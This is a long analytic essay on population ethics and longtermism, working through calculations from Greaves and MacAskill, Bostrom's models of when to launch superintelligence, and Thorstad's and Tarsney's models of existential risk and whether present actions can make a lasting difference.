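On the total view, the short future is worth 6 × 10¹¹ and the long one about 5 × 10¹⁵, so 99.99% of the long future's value lies beyond year 100. The usual objection to this view is that it implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, which says that for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Karnofsky's *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good* gives a harsher version, in which enough mediocre lives outweigh both 10¹⁸ happy lives forgone and 10¹⁸ lives of horrible suffering.

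**The average view** ranks outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, including the roughly 100 billion people who have lived so far. This average can't be divided into a part before year 100 and a part after it, but we can compare the average with and without the long future. If past people's welfare was also 60, the long future lowers the average from 60 to 50, so extinction is better on this view. If past people averaged 20, the long future raises the average from about 24 to about 50. Whether humanity should continue would therefore depend on how happy people were in ancient Egypt, which is hard to believe.

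**Critical-level views** measure the value a life adds as its welfare minus some positive critical level. With a critical level of 40, each later life in the long future adds 10, for a total of about 10¹⁵. With a critical level of 55, each subtracts 5, for a total loss of 5 × 10¹⁴. The far future dominates the total in both cases, but in the second we should hope it never comes about. This is awkward for anyone who adopts a high critical level to escape the repugnant conclusion, because the level has to be high enough to exclude lives that people are glad to have.

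**Neutral views** hold that adding a person with a good life makes an outcome neither better nor worse, so the later lives in a long future give no reason to prefer it. Unlike views that count only people alive now, they can still count the welfare of future people who will exist in any case.

Bramble defends something close to neutrality. He imagines a distant utopia whose people have achieved everything they want and unanimously decide to have no children. Their extinction prevents trillions of happy lives, yet he finds nothing to regret in it. He also imagines a wand that would create trillions of happy beings in a part of the universe nobody can ever reach, and thinks that someone who puts it down without using it does nothing bad. But the wand case may show only that there is no duty to create happy beings, and a world with them could still be better.

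**Bounded views** put a ceiling on value, so each addition counts for less as the total grows. A simple version gives an outcome with total welfare W the value W/(W + K), where the ceiling is 1 and K is the welfare needed to reach half of it. If the next century's welfare equals K, the short future is worth 0.5 and the long one 0.9999, so half of the long future's value lies beyond year 100. If K is ten times smaller, only about 9% does. Either way, the largest population estimates barely affect the result. With the larger K, increasing the long future from 10¹⁴ lives to 10²⁴ adds about one part in 8,000 to its value.

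### Whether a world without us would be worse

The procreation asymmetry combines neutrality about creating happy people with the common belief that creating a miserable person makes the world worse. Karnofsky illustrates an apparent problem with a case in which humanity has a 99% chance of a huge flourishing civilisation and a 1% chance of an equally huge dystopia. Under the asymmetry, the possible dystopia seems to count against survival while the possible flourishing civilisation adds nothing in its favour, so extinction would be better.

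Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, argues that this does not follow. The inference assumes that a bad thing plus a neutral thing must be bad overall, and people who accept neutrality have a strong reason to deny it. His argument uses small populations like these:

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | does not exist |
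| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

By neutrality, B is not worse than A. C has the same people as B, a higher total and perfect equality, so C is better than B and therefore not worse than A. But C differs from A only by a loss to Afryea, which is bad, and an extra good life, which is supposed to be neutral, so the neutral addition has cancelled the loss. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" and thinks it is a reason to reject neutrality altogether. Mogensen uses it to defend people who accept the asymmetry, because a similar example shows that enough good lives can also cancel the badness of creating a miserable one.

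Greedy neutrality cancels good things too. Suppose Afryea lives alone with welfare 5. In a second outcome, her welfare is 6 and Beom-seok also exists, with welfare 1. It would be better if both had 5, but by neutrality even that is not better than Afryea living alone with 5. So the second outcome is not better than the first, despite Afryea's gain. In the same way, new good lives could cancel whatever else might make survival valuable, such as art or knowledge. The asymmetry makes it difficult to say that a world without us would be worse, though it does not imply that such a world would be better.

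Mogensen also finds complications in most other views. The total view has to count animals, and a large human population may displace a much larger number of wild ones. A positive critical level implies that most animal lives make the world worse, even if they are slightly worth living, so our destruction of wildlife would count in our favour. On the average view, if wild animals have made average welfare to date negative, adding mildly unhappy people could improve the world.

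Mogensen also questions Parfit's appeal to humanity's highest achievements. If the general standard of achievement matters rather than the peaks, a long and comfortable decline could make human history worse as a whole. He compares this to a film director whose career would have been better if they had retired early. Concern for equality may also count against survival, since more people means more inequalities between them. This argument depends on adding up the inequalities and giving no credit for pairs of people who are equal.

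Karnofsky would spend a good part of $1 billion on reducing existential risks, but probably not most of it, if arguments like these were the only reason to do so. In fact, he is concerned about these risks mainly because he thinks they are large and neglected.

### Preventing extinction and improving what comes after

Greaves and MacAskill claim that their conclusion still holds under many of these changes. They concede that the value of preventing extinction depends on controversial views about adding people. But some far-future programmes would improve the lives of a large population that will exist either way, which is good on almost any view. Their example is preventing a takeover by an AI system, or by a dictator using one, after which a vast civilisation would continue under bad rule.

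In the table below, the middle column gives the effect of reaching the long future instead of the short one. The last column gives the effect of raising the welfare of everyone who lives after the first century of the long future from 50 to 51.

| View | Preventing extinction | Improving later lives |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Gain of 5 × 10¹⁵ | Gain of 10¹⁴ |
| Average, past lives at 60 | Average falls by 10 | Average rises by 1 |
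| Average, past lives at 20 | Average rises by 26 | Average rises by 1 |
| Critical level of 40 | Gain of 10¹⁵ | Gain of 10¹⁴ |
| Critical level of 55 | Loss of 5 × 10¹⁴ | Gain of 10¹⁴ |
| Neutral | Neither better nor worse | Gain of 10¹⁴ on most versions |
| Bounded, halfway after one century | Gain of half the ceiling | Gain of two millionths of the ceiling |

Improving later lives is good in every row. The bounded gain is small, but it is about 10,000 times the gain from giving everyone in the first century an extra point. The ratio is also about 10,000 on the total, average and critical-level views, because the later people outnumber the earlier ones by that much. With a 1% rate of pure time preference, however, an extra point for everyone in the first century is worth more than an extra point for everyone afterwards.

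The exception among neutral views is the strictest person-affecting view, which holds that two outcomes cannot be compared if they contain different people. Since our choices change who is born later, no policy could improve the far future on this view. Greaves and MacAskill reject it as implausible.

The size of the population also has to stay roughly fixed. Some philosophers replace the single critical level with a range, and hold that adding a life with welfare in that range is neither better nor worse. With a range from 0 to 50, a policy that raised everyone's welfare from 50 to 51 but left 5% fewer people would not count as an improvement. An AI takeover could easily change the population by far more than 5%.

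Greaves and MacAskill also say that aversion to risk strengthens their case, since the programmes reduce the chance of catastrophe. This is more convincing as a reason to improve the future than as a reason to make sure there is one, because survival is itself risky. Suppose survival offers a 70% chance of a future worth 100 and a 30% chance of one worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 40. A cautious person might instead start from the worst outcome and add the possible gain of 200 multiplied by the square of its probability. That gives −100 + 200 × 0.49 = −2, which is worse than extinction. Mogensen disputes an argument that we must be this cautious on behalf of future people, but anyone who chooses to be could want a better future without wanting to guarantee a long one.

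Of the programmes with cost estimates, only AI safety clearly retains far-future value when the case rests on improving later lives. The estimates for asteroids and pandemics cover only extinction, so a neutral view removes their far-future value. The AI estimate covers both extinction and bad futures, and Greaves and MacAskill do not say how the risk divides between them. If only a tenth of AI catastrophes left a large population with lives bad enough to make the loss comparable to extinction, $100 spent on AI safety would still be worth 10 lives on the restricted estimate, or 400 times as much as $100 spent on bednets.

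## What follows if only people alive now count

On a narrower view than neutrality, only people alive now count. The far future then matters only if some of them live to see it. Bostrom has twice worked out what this view implies.

### Extinction as one disaster among others

In the second half of his 2003 paper, Bostrom asked whether a utilitarian who cares mainly about existing people should favour speed or safety. If none of these people will live long enough to benefit from settling space, each would lose perhaps 40 years of life on average in a sudden extinction, or 240 billion years in total for the six billion people then alive. Bostrom called this a large disaster, but roughly of the same order as poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing the risk of extinction would be very important but would not take priority over everything else.

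We can estimate the effect by taking Greaves and MacAskill's cost estimates and counting only the roughly 8.3 billion people now alive instead of all future lives. On their 2021 assumptions, $100 spent on AI safety would save about 0.008 existing lives, a third of the 0.025 that bednets save. If the risk from AI is 10% instead of 0.1%, the same money saves 0.8 lives, over 30 times as many as bednets. Their pandemic programme saves only about 0.0000015 lives per $100 by preventing extinction, although it would also prevent smaller outbreaks. The AI and pandemic estimates are generous because they assume that a catastrophe at any point this century would kill everyone alive today, when many of these people will have died by the later decades. Someone who cares only about people alive now could still put AI safety first, but only if she thinks the danger is large and fairly close.

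Bostrom then considered whether some people alive now will live long enough to benefit from advanced technology. Technological forecasts are so unreliable that he thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1%. Extra wealth adds little to a billionaire's welfare today, but future technology might turn resources into much longer lives and greater mental powers. If the benefits did not diminish, even a 1% chance of living for billions of years would be worth far more than 40 ordinary years.

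People alive now would then have an enormous stake in the future, but only if they survived until the technology arrived. A total utilitarian would always put safety first, but someone who counts only existing people has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that these people will die of old age before the technology arrives.

### A yes-or-no choice

Bostrom (2026) quantifies this balance in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because people who refuse to play it are safe.

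His simplest model offers two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average, which is global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, he supposes that medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 1 in 1,400, so that people live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

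(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the cutoff is 98.6%.

Nearly all of this tolerance for risk comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the cutoff would be 33%. In the model, failure means only death, but some of the paper's readers feared that a few powerful people could use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years as bad as the 1,400 years after success would be good, the cutoff would be 49%.

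### Waiting for safety

Launching now or never leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's next model, people have a yearly death rate of 1 in 40 before the launch (m₀) and 1 in 1,400 after it (m₁). The risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year. Life expectancy is then highest if the launch happens as soon as the risk is no greater than

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

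where r is the rate at which the risk declines, about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year. Roughly speaking, while the risk is above this level, another year of safety work saves more lives in expectation than ordinary mortality takes. The table gives this threshold along with waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
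|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls slowly. With a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the formula gives a wait of about 31 years (the paper's table has 14.3, apparently by mistake). If there is no progress, waiting achieves nothing, and the model reduces to a choice between now and never.

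To see what drives these results, suppose that a launch today would carry a 50% risk, which falls by 5% a year. Launching at once gives a life expectancy of 700 years. Waiting nearly nine years, until the risk is 32%, gives the maximum, 774 years. Waiting 50 years would bring the risk below 4%, but life expectancy would be only about 414 years, because more than 70% of the people now alive would die before the launch. A total utilitarian would consider the 50-year delay a very small loss.

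### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

Pure time preference reduces the gain from living longer. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. If the choice is between now and never, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%.

Bostrom next supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, which raises the cutoff to 72%. Finally, he assumes that each extra year is worth less the more years a person has. On the curve he takes from health economics, twice as many years are about 1.67 times as valuable. Someone with these preferences would turn down a coin flip between doubling her remaining life and dying at once, but would accept the gamble if the chance of doubling were above 60%.

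The table adds these assumptions one at a time, with the risk falling by 10% a year throughout.

| Assumption added | Wait if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (years of life only) | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% yearly discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years count for less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

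None of these changes affects the overall result much. Even in the last row, the risk at launch is between 18% and 21%, so a person with fairly ordinary caution about her own lifespan would accept about a one-in-five chance that everyone dies.

With a 3% discount rate and the same rate of safety progress, an immediate launch is never best if the risk is above about 34%, however good life afterwards would be, because a short wait makes people more likely to reach that life. If life after launch would be much better than life now, a higher discount rate favours launching sooner. Raising the rate from 3% to 5% shortens the 6.7-year wait in the table to 5.7 years.

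### When to pause

Safety may not improve at a steady rate. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers have the finished system to study, followed by diminishing returns. In one scenario, superintelligence becomes available in ten years, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. It then falls by 70% a year for a few months and 25% a year for another year, before progress slows again. If the risk is 50% today, the best pause after those ten years lasts 1.3 years, which covers the period of rapid progress. If decision-makers could also choose when the technology arrives, they should get it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

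This advice depends on the burst of progress, an assumption not based on measurements, and on people continuing to die at present rates. With superintelligence available now and a 50% risk, the best pause is again 1.3 years. But if anti-ageing medicine had already cut the yearly death rate to 1 in 1,400, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 with a discount rate of 1.5%. Bostrom does not estimate how likely such medicine is without superintelligence, although it would remove much of the reason to hurry.

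He also considers a version in which nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Researchers test it repeatedly, and a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe has a 20% chance of failing each test. Decision-makers do best by launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. Tests like these can identify a terrible system, but they cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

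Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. It leaves out future generations, and it treats the launch date as something one person could set. Real pauses could go wrong by pushing work into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or by becoming permanent bans.

### Priority to the worse off

An average over everyone alive hides conflicts between their interests. A healthy 20-year-old can wait decades for a safer launch, while an 85-year-old probably cannot. People who are poor or ill also have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Bostrom concludes that the best date is probably earlier if benefits to worse-off people get extra weight, as they do on a prioritarian view.

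The old are not obviously worse off than the young, since they have already had more life. Bostrom considers a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same genetic disease. Both will die at 30 without treatment, and there is only one dose, which would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just from having lived fewer years so far, and prefers to compare how long people will live in total.

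On another view, about seventy years make a full life and further years add little. This would favour a later launch, because the young would have the most to lose from a catastrophe. Bostrom replies that extra years seem unattractive because they now come with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would trade at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health, which suggests that they still wanted more life.

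### What a year of delay costs

About 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose that ordinary deaths stop at the launch, that a failed launch kills everyone, and that all lives count equally. If the launch is delayed by a year, 0.75% of living people die before it, so the delay must cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. The exact figure is slightly lower because some of those who die during the delay would otherwise have died in the catastrophe. If the starting risk is 10%, the required reduction is 0.68 points.

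On the total view, Bostrom's exchange rate implies that a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces existential risk by about one in a billion. If only people alive now count, the reduction must be several million times as large.

Suppose AI companies and governments are considering a two-year slowdown. If only people alive now count, the slowdown means losing about 1.5% of them. If the risk from AI is 10%, the median estimate in the most recent survey of AI researchers, the slowdown is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to about 8.6%. If the risk is 1%, the slowdown is not worthwhile even if it eliminates the risk. On the total view, it would be worthwhile in both cases if it reduced the risk by a few parts in a billion.

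These figures hold only if superintelligence cures nearly everything people die of and everyone gets the cures. If only some people got them, a delay would cause fewer deaths.

Bostrom's models make short delays look worse than this. They use a yearly death rate of 2.5% (1 in 40), which is more than three times the real one. He chose it to match an average of 40 remaining years, but deaths are concentrated in old age, so the real rate starts low and rises as the people now alive grow older. If we use 0.75% in his formula for years of life, with the risk falling by 10% a year, people should wait until the risk reaches about 6% instead of 19%. This threshold would rise as they aged, but from a starting risk of 20%, the best wait would still be several years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's table.

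The total view's exchange rate is also too simple, because it leaves out the chance that something else destroys civilisation in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) includes this danger and treats humanity as a single decision-maker. Humanity should then launch AGI once waiting improves safety no faster than it adds risk of extinction from other causes. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be worth taking. People who care only about their own survival should accept even more risk, since they could also die of ordinary causes while they wait. For this reason, Binder warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

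### What living people care about

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom leaves out most of what living people want. He guesses, without survey evidence, that few people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. People might refuse because they don't want to live that long, because they don't believe the offer, or because they are thinking of everyone else who would die. Only disbelief would leave Bostrom's calculation intact as an account of what they want. Häggström also thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble, which is a question about rights as well as life expectancy.

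A commenter on the paper raised a different problem. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk of catastrophe can also mean the expected share of people killed. If so, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the second deal horrible, yet anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think the first is worse, because the surviving 3% could have descendants. The same problem arises with smaller numbers in the later models, where a launch at 21% risk corresponds to killing about 1.7 billion people to extend the lives of the rest.

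Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when it would be acceptable. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that the lottery produces very unequal outcomes. Both differences seem real, but they also mean that expected years of life are not enough to decide whether to kill some people for the benefit of others. It is unclear why expected years should then be enough to decide whether to risk everyone's death.

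Many people also want their children to have good lives. Bostrom answers that people care about their parents too, and that parents benefit from an earlier launch, so the two concerns roughly cancel out. This works for relatives already alive, but not for unborn grandchildren or the wish that the world should go on, because no opposing concern offsets these. Another commenter, in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, pointed out that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality, in which case humanity would probably be extinct by now.

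Bostrom agreed that people have wishes of this kind, and said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He sees it as one component of a more complex view, or as one party in a "moral parliament" where delegates for rival moral theories bargain over what to do. He thinks it is useful to study each component separately.

In a mixed view, even a little concern for the future can change the answer a lot. One reader reran the basic model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. In the earlier example, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, they could wait about 22 years instead of nine. The risk at launch would fall from 32% to about 16%, and they could still expect to live for nearly 700 years.

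## Whether present actions can make a lasting difference

However many lives the future holds, it gives people a reason to act only if they can foreseeably change how it goes. Suppose a merchant paid for a town well in the year 1000. His neighbours had cleaner water for a few generations, but he had no way of knowing whether anyone in 2026 would be better off for it. Greaves and MacAskill call the general form of this worry the washing-out hypothesis, which holds that the difference in expected value between two options shrinks so fast over time that near-term effects matter most. They accept that this is true of some decisions. If it were true of all decisions, strong longtermism would be false even with 10²⁴ lives to come.

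Research on forecasting gives the worry some support. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney 2023) discusses Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions declines towards chance about five years out. Tarsney thinks Tetlock may be too pessimistic about the data, because the predictions stayed significantly better than chance. But Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts that look more than a century ahead, so nobody seems to have measured how well people predict on the timescale that matters here.

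### Persistent states

Greaves and MacAskill reply that some effects do not fade. They define a persistent state as a condition that, once the world enters it, can be expected to last for an extremely long time. If the world may soon settle into either of two such states, one much better than the other, anything people do now to change the odds has effects that last as long as the states do. Extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state, since humans have almost no chance of evolving a second time. Greaves and MacAskill also count humanity's survival and permanent rule by an AI system as persistent states.

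An effect can last without being important. Tarsney points out that someone who buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground can be fairly confident it will still be there in a million years. An action can also have important effects for a long time without putting the world into a state that persists. For example, if the quality of a society's moral values drifted up and down at random, improving them by one step today would raise their expected quality by one step at every later date.

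The weak point in the reply is the claim that survival is persistent. Unlike extinction, survival can end, so preventing a pandemic from killing everyone adds little to the future if a war kills everyone a century later.

### What one century's safety is worth

Ord proposed a simple way to calculate how much this matters, and the philosopher David Thorstad developed it in *High risk, low reward*. Suppose each century that humanity survives has value v, and each century carries the same probability r of extinction. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is then

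V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …

Multiplying the whole series by 1 − r removes its first term and leaves the rest unchanged. So V − (1 − r)V = v(1 − r), which gives

V = v(1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only 4v, or as much as four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. It raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. Surviving is worth v for this century plus V for everything after it, which totals v/r. The programme therefore gains fr × v/r = fv.

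The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving the risk is worth half a century, or 0.5v, whether it starts at 20% or 2%. A higher risk leaves more to prevent, but it also shortens the expected future that prevention would save. Even a programme that removed all of this century's risk would gain only v. Thorstad concludes that believing in a high risk of extinction does not help the case for preventing it. If we measure programmes by the percentage points they cut, a high risk weakens the case. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5v when the risk is 0.2%, but 0.005v when it is 20%.

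One objection is that later centuries could be worth more than this one, because they could contain more people with better lives. Thorstad considers cases where the value per century grows in proportion to the time elapsed, to its square, or to its cube. We would expect cubic growth from a civilisation that settles space in every direction at a steady speed. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

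| Growth in the value of later centuries | Risk of 20% per century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth can make the gain huge, but mostly if we assume the risk is low. The exception is cubic growth, where a small programme is worth 60 centuries even at a 20% risk per century. But this assumes that the expansion begins at once. If it began in a thousand years, humanity would have only an 11% chance of surviving until then. Thorstad also doubts that the population will keep growing, since leading demographic models project that it will shrink.

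A programme might also reduce risk in later centuries, for example by founding institutions that last. Cutting the risk to zero for the next N centuries gains N × v, where v is the value of one century, so an institution would have to last for a very long time to make an astronomical difference. If the risk starts at 20% per century, even cutting it by a tenth in every future century gains only five-ninths of v, while cutting it by nine-tenths gains 45v.

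Preventing extinction still matters under these results. If the total extinction risk is 20% per century, AI carries a 10% risk this century, and $1 billion removes a hundredth of that AI risk, then $100 would save about five lives in expectation, assuming ten billion lives per century. That is 200 times as many as the same money would save through bednets. But one of the five lives would be in this century, so the far future would contribute four times as much as the near future, rather than trillions of times as much.

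### If the danger is temporary

Many people who think the risk is high now also expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has the technology to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. Civilisations that get through this period become much safer.

Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards. The two dangerous centuries are worth 0.8v + 0.64v = 1.44v in expectation. Humanity has a 64% chance of reaching the safe period, which is worth 0.9999v / 0.0001 = 9,999v. The expected value of the future is therefore

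1.44v + 0.64 × 9,999v ≈ 6,400v

compared with 4v if the risk stayed at 20%. A programme that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, raises the chance of reaching safety from 64% to 65.6%. This is worth about 160v, or 1,600 times as much as the same programme in a world where the danger never falls. (Thorstad's text gives this figure for a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula and table give 16v there.)

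The value depends heavily on how long the danger lasts and how far it falls.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of death every day. One will be safe if she survives the weekend, so she should do almost anything to improve her chances. The other will be safe only after a year, which she has practically no chance of surviving, so she would do better to enjoy the days she has.

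### Whether the danger will fall

Ord puts natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) per century. For the total risk to be that low, human-made risks would have to fall to almost nothing. Future technology will probably be more powerful than ours, so such a fall needs an explanation.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord thinks that civilisation as a whole can acquire virtues such as patience and unity even if individuals do not change much. Thorstad finds this too vague to support such a large fall in risk. He argues that if countries united and cared about everyone's survival instead of only their own citizens', a country with 5% of the world's population would have twenty times as many people to protect, and so at most twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk. But a fall from 20% to 0.01% is a reduction by a factor of 2,000.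 As for patience, some countries have appointed commissioners to protect future generations, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

An economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a more precise reason for optimism. In the model, existential risk rises with the output of consumer goods, C, and falls with the output of safety goods, H:

risk = δ × C^ε × H^(−β)

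where δ, ε and β are constants. As people get richer, more consumption adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose in a catastrophe. A society that allocates its workers and researchers optimally will therefore move them from consumption to safety. Aschenbrenner proves that, under certain conditions, the risk may rise for a while but eventually falls towards zero, leaving a real chance that humanity survives for billions of years.

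Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he doubts that consumption creates most of the danger. Engineered viruses and misaligned AI come from new technology, and safety research can also produce dangerous technology. For example, a system that could deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also deflect one towards it, and Ord thinks developing such systems would be a bad idea. Real societies also do not allocate resources optimally, because each country would rather let others pay for global safety and elections reward quick results.

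Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but Ord estimates that nearly all of this century's existential risk, which he puts at one in six, is human-made. A hostile superintelligence that controlled the Earth could probably defeat a colony on Mars. Settlements many light years apart would be safer, since they would have years to prepare for a disaster spreading from elsewhere. However, humanity is unlikely to establish them within the next few millennia, and the table shows that a fall in risk is worth little if it comes that late.

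Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI itself ends the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single authority that can manage the other risks. This is a serious omission, because many people who think existential risk is high attribute much of it to AI. If controlling AI is mainly a one-time problem, the risk could fall sharply once it is solved.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) questions whether AI poses such a large risk. Thorstad argues that AI systems might find power useful without being willing to disempower humanity to get it, just as money is useful for almost any goal but most people would not rob a bank for it. If he is right, total risk is lower and the future is probably longer, but there is also less risk for AI safety spending to remove.

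Even if we accept Thorstad's criticisms, we should ignore the possibility that the risk will fall only if we are very confident that it won't. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% and gives the fall described above a 1% chance. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 0.99 × 0.1v + 0.01 × 160v, or about 1.7v, and nearly all of this comes from the 1% chance. The scenario in which risk falls would contribute less than the one in which it stays constant only if its probability were below about 1 in 1,600. Thorstad shows that the arguments for a fall are incomplete, but this is not enough to justify a probability that low.

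### Events that cancel the effect

Extinction is only one way for a programme to lose its effect. Tarsney models all of them together as "exogenous nullifying events". Suppose a programme prevents humanity's extinction. A later catastrophe might kill everyone anyway, which would end the benefit. Or, if humanity had died out, another civilisation might have arisen and done just as well, and from that time on the programme would make no difference. Tarsney assumes that such events occur at a constant yearly rate r, so the chance that none has occurred after t years is e^(−rt). The expected value of the programme is

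p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

where p is the amount by which it raises the probability that the world is in the good state when the count begins, and v(t) is the yearly value of civilisation. Tarsney starts the count a thousand years from now. A high risk over the next few centuries is therefore compatible with a low r.

Tarsney compares spending $1 million on public health programmes in poor countries with spending it on research to prevent pandemics that could end civilisation. The health programmes would produce about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in full health. For the pandemic research, he chooses mostly pessimistic figures to see whether it could still do more good. He assumes that humanity could change the chance of survival by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years. He calculates that $1 million pays for about two trillionths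 of all the work humanity will do in that time, so he sets p, the change in the chance of survival from spending $1 million, at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

In one version of the model, civilisation spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, and its value grows with the number of stars it reaches. Tarsney admits that this speed is less cautious than his other assumptions, though he thinks much higher speeds may be possible. The research then does better than public health if r is below about 0.000135 per year, or roughly 1.3% per century. A constant 20% risk per century would put r at about 17 times that threshold.

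In another version, civilisation never leaves its home system, and ten billion people live in full health on Earth for as long as it lasts. The research is worth 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 10¹⁰ / r life years, which is more than 10,000 only if r is below 1 in 50 million per year. Civilisation would have to last more than 50 million years on average, far longer than a typical mammal species lasts.

But the result depends as much on p as on r. Tarsney notes that published estimates of the danger from biotechnology would allow a p as high as 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, if we ignore the difference between one century and ten. The case for the far future would then hold on Earth alone for r up to 0.08% per year, or about 8% per century.

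Nobody knows r to within a factor of ten, and this uncertainty raises the expected value of trying to influence the far future. If value grows as the cube of time, the integral is proportional to 1/r⁴, so the programme is 10,000 times as valuable if r is ten times lower. A 1% chance that r is ten times lower than one's best guess therefore adds about 100 times as much expected value as the best guess itself. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value. But on some plausible views of the world, the case depends on tiny probabilities that the future will be both very large and very stable.

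### Cluelessness

Both models assume that we know whether a programme makes the future better or worse. But even a trip to the shops can have enormous, unpredictable effects. It might delay a stranger by a few seconds and so change which child she conceives, and that child's descendants will affect the rest of history. Greaves and MacAskill think we can usually ignore such effects in everyday choices. Going to the shops is no more likely than staying at home to lead to the birth of a tyrant in 2300, so the possibilities cancel out in expectation.

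They do not think the same is true of AI safety, because its supporters are trying to produce a particular effect, and it would be too pessimistic to say they are no more likely to succeed than to make things worse. The supporters need only a small advantage. Suppose a programme has a 51% chance of reducing the risk and a 49% chance of increasing it by the same amount. Its expected benefit is a fiftieth of what it would be if it always helped. On the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, it would save an expected two lives per $100 instead of 100, which is still more than bednets save. If the chances were reversed, the result would be an expected loss of two lives per $100.

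People who know very little may be wrong to use exact probabilities. Some philosophers think they should use a range instead, and call one option better only if it is better at every point in the range. If the chance that the programme helps is somewhere between 45% and 60%, the result ranges from ten lives lost to 20 lives saved, so the programme is neither better nor worse than bednets. Greaves and MacAskill reply that no reasonable range would include figures low enough to make bednets better, though they are less sure of this than of their reply about exact probabilities. The reply is stronger against doubts about how much a programme helps than about whether it helps. But the comparison leaves out the long-run effects of bednets, for example on population and politics. Someone who cannot judge the long-run effects of either option has no reason to conclude that bednets are better overall.

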